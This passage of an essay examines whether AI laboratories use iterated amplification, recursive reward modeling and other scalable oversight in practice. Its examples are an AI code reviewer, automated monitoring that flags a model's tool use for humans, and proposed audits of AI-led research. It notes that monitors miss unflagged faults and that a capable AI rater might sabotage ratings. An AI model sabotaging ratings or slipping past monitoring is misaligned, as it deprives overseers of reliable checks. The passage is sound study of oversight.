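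Whether they are right depends on what counts as a protocol. If the word covers only complete schemes such as IDA, recursive reward modeling and debate, the laboratories' reports contain no clear counterexample. For example, OpenAI's description of Astra's alignment training mentions neither amplification nor debate. The model learned to apply OpenAI's written principles by working through many varied examples. It also practised using common sense as an agent, responding to signs of mental health problems and resisting malicious instructions.

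On a broader definition, OpenAI's code reviewer is a counterexample. In a talk, Maja Trębacz presented her and her colleagues' work on it as "scalable oversight in practice" and defined the aim as making people's ability to verify code grow as fast as AI's ability to produce it. The reviewer examines every change that OpenAI's staff propose to the company's code, and Trębacz and colleagues report that over 80% of developers' reactions to it are positive. A frontier laboratory is therefore using a model daily to help people judge another model's work, which is the first step of recursive reward modeling. But positive reactions don't show that people catch the serious mistakes, and the reviewer helps people check finished code, whereas recursive reward modeling uses a series of assistants that each help people train the next.

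OpenAI's monitoring of Astra also lets a few people supervise more work. An automated system watches all internal work in which Astra uses tools and alerts people who can stop it. OpenAI has added similar monitoring for outside customers, which takes significant computation. People see only the cases the system flags, so they don't see the faults it misses.

The published record could also be incomplete. According to *Behold Mythos!*, Anthropic disclosed little about how it built Claude Mythos 5 and Claude Fable 5. Anthropic lists the sources of the models' training data in general terms, including synthetic data, which models produce. This description is too broad to show whether Anthropic used amplification to produce any of that data. Bodkin and colleagues' claim is about documented cases, so it can't establish what laboratories do without publishing it.

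In 2025, Jain and colleagues at Google DeepMind listed iterated amplification and recursive reward modeling among methods that researchers had proposed but "not yet evaluated on realistic tasks". OpenAI's work on summarizing books is an exception, though it covered only part of IDA. The claim still holds for the complete loop, in which people choose the subquestions and each new model learns to answer without those subquestions.

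Jain and colleagues' fact-checker uses several elements of IDA. People wrote demonstrations in which they split a sentence into separate claims, searched the web for evidence on each, selected quotations, explained their verdicts and combined those verdicts into one. Google DeepMind trained a version of Gemini 1.5 Pro to follow the same steps. This applies task decomposition to real answers Gemini had given users. But one model performs all the steps, and Jain and colleagues didn't use its verdicts to train a faster model that could then help with harder sentences.

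Jain and colleagues say that developers already use human judgment to train and test AI raters. People therefore still influence the training signal even where a model gives most of the ratings. Jain and colleagues expect this to remain necessary because human values change and because a sufficiently capable rater might sabotage the ratings. In IDA, by contrast, H or a close imitation of H helps produce every answer that the next model learns from.

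### People in the larger loop

An AI laboratory may be the closest thing to an amplified team with people in it, because staff and many copies of a model work together to build the next one. Bodkin and colleagues cite Anthropic's estimate that by August 2026 Claude led 26% of the company's research and development. "Led" means Claude did most of a task from a general request while a person supervised, corrected and approved the work. The team affects the next model through the code, data and training methods it produces, whereas in IDA the next model learns to reproduce the team's decisions.

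In this larger loop, people can approve work that they don't understand. Daniel Selsam, a researcher at OpenAI, wrote that researchers were losing "the ability and the will" to take true ownership of research done by models, and that he barely looked at raw code anymore. A colleague saw no choice but to have another copy of Astra read what the first had produced. Bodkin and colleagues found that the amount of code in leading open-source AI projects had grown while human reviewers made fewer comments per line.

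They conclude that AI could produce more output than people can check long before any of it is too difficult for experts. IDA's inventors concentrated on difficulty. A person who could understand each of a thousand reports may still have time to read only ten, and a mistake in the others can enter the next model's training. If someone notices the mistake later, correcting it may mean training the model again.

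Bodkin and colleagues propose that independent auditors regularly choose a piece of research and ask the people responsible to explain it without AI help. At least one of them would have to understand each important aspect, but nobody would have to explain why a model behaves as it does, since researchers often don't know. If the group failed, the laboratory would stop developing that work until they could explain it. IDA requires H to understand the helpers' replies well enough to combine them. The audits would restore part of that requirement, but only for the work the auditors choose.
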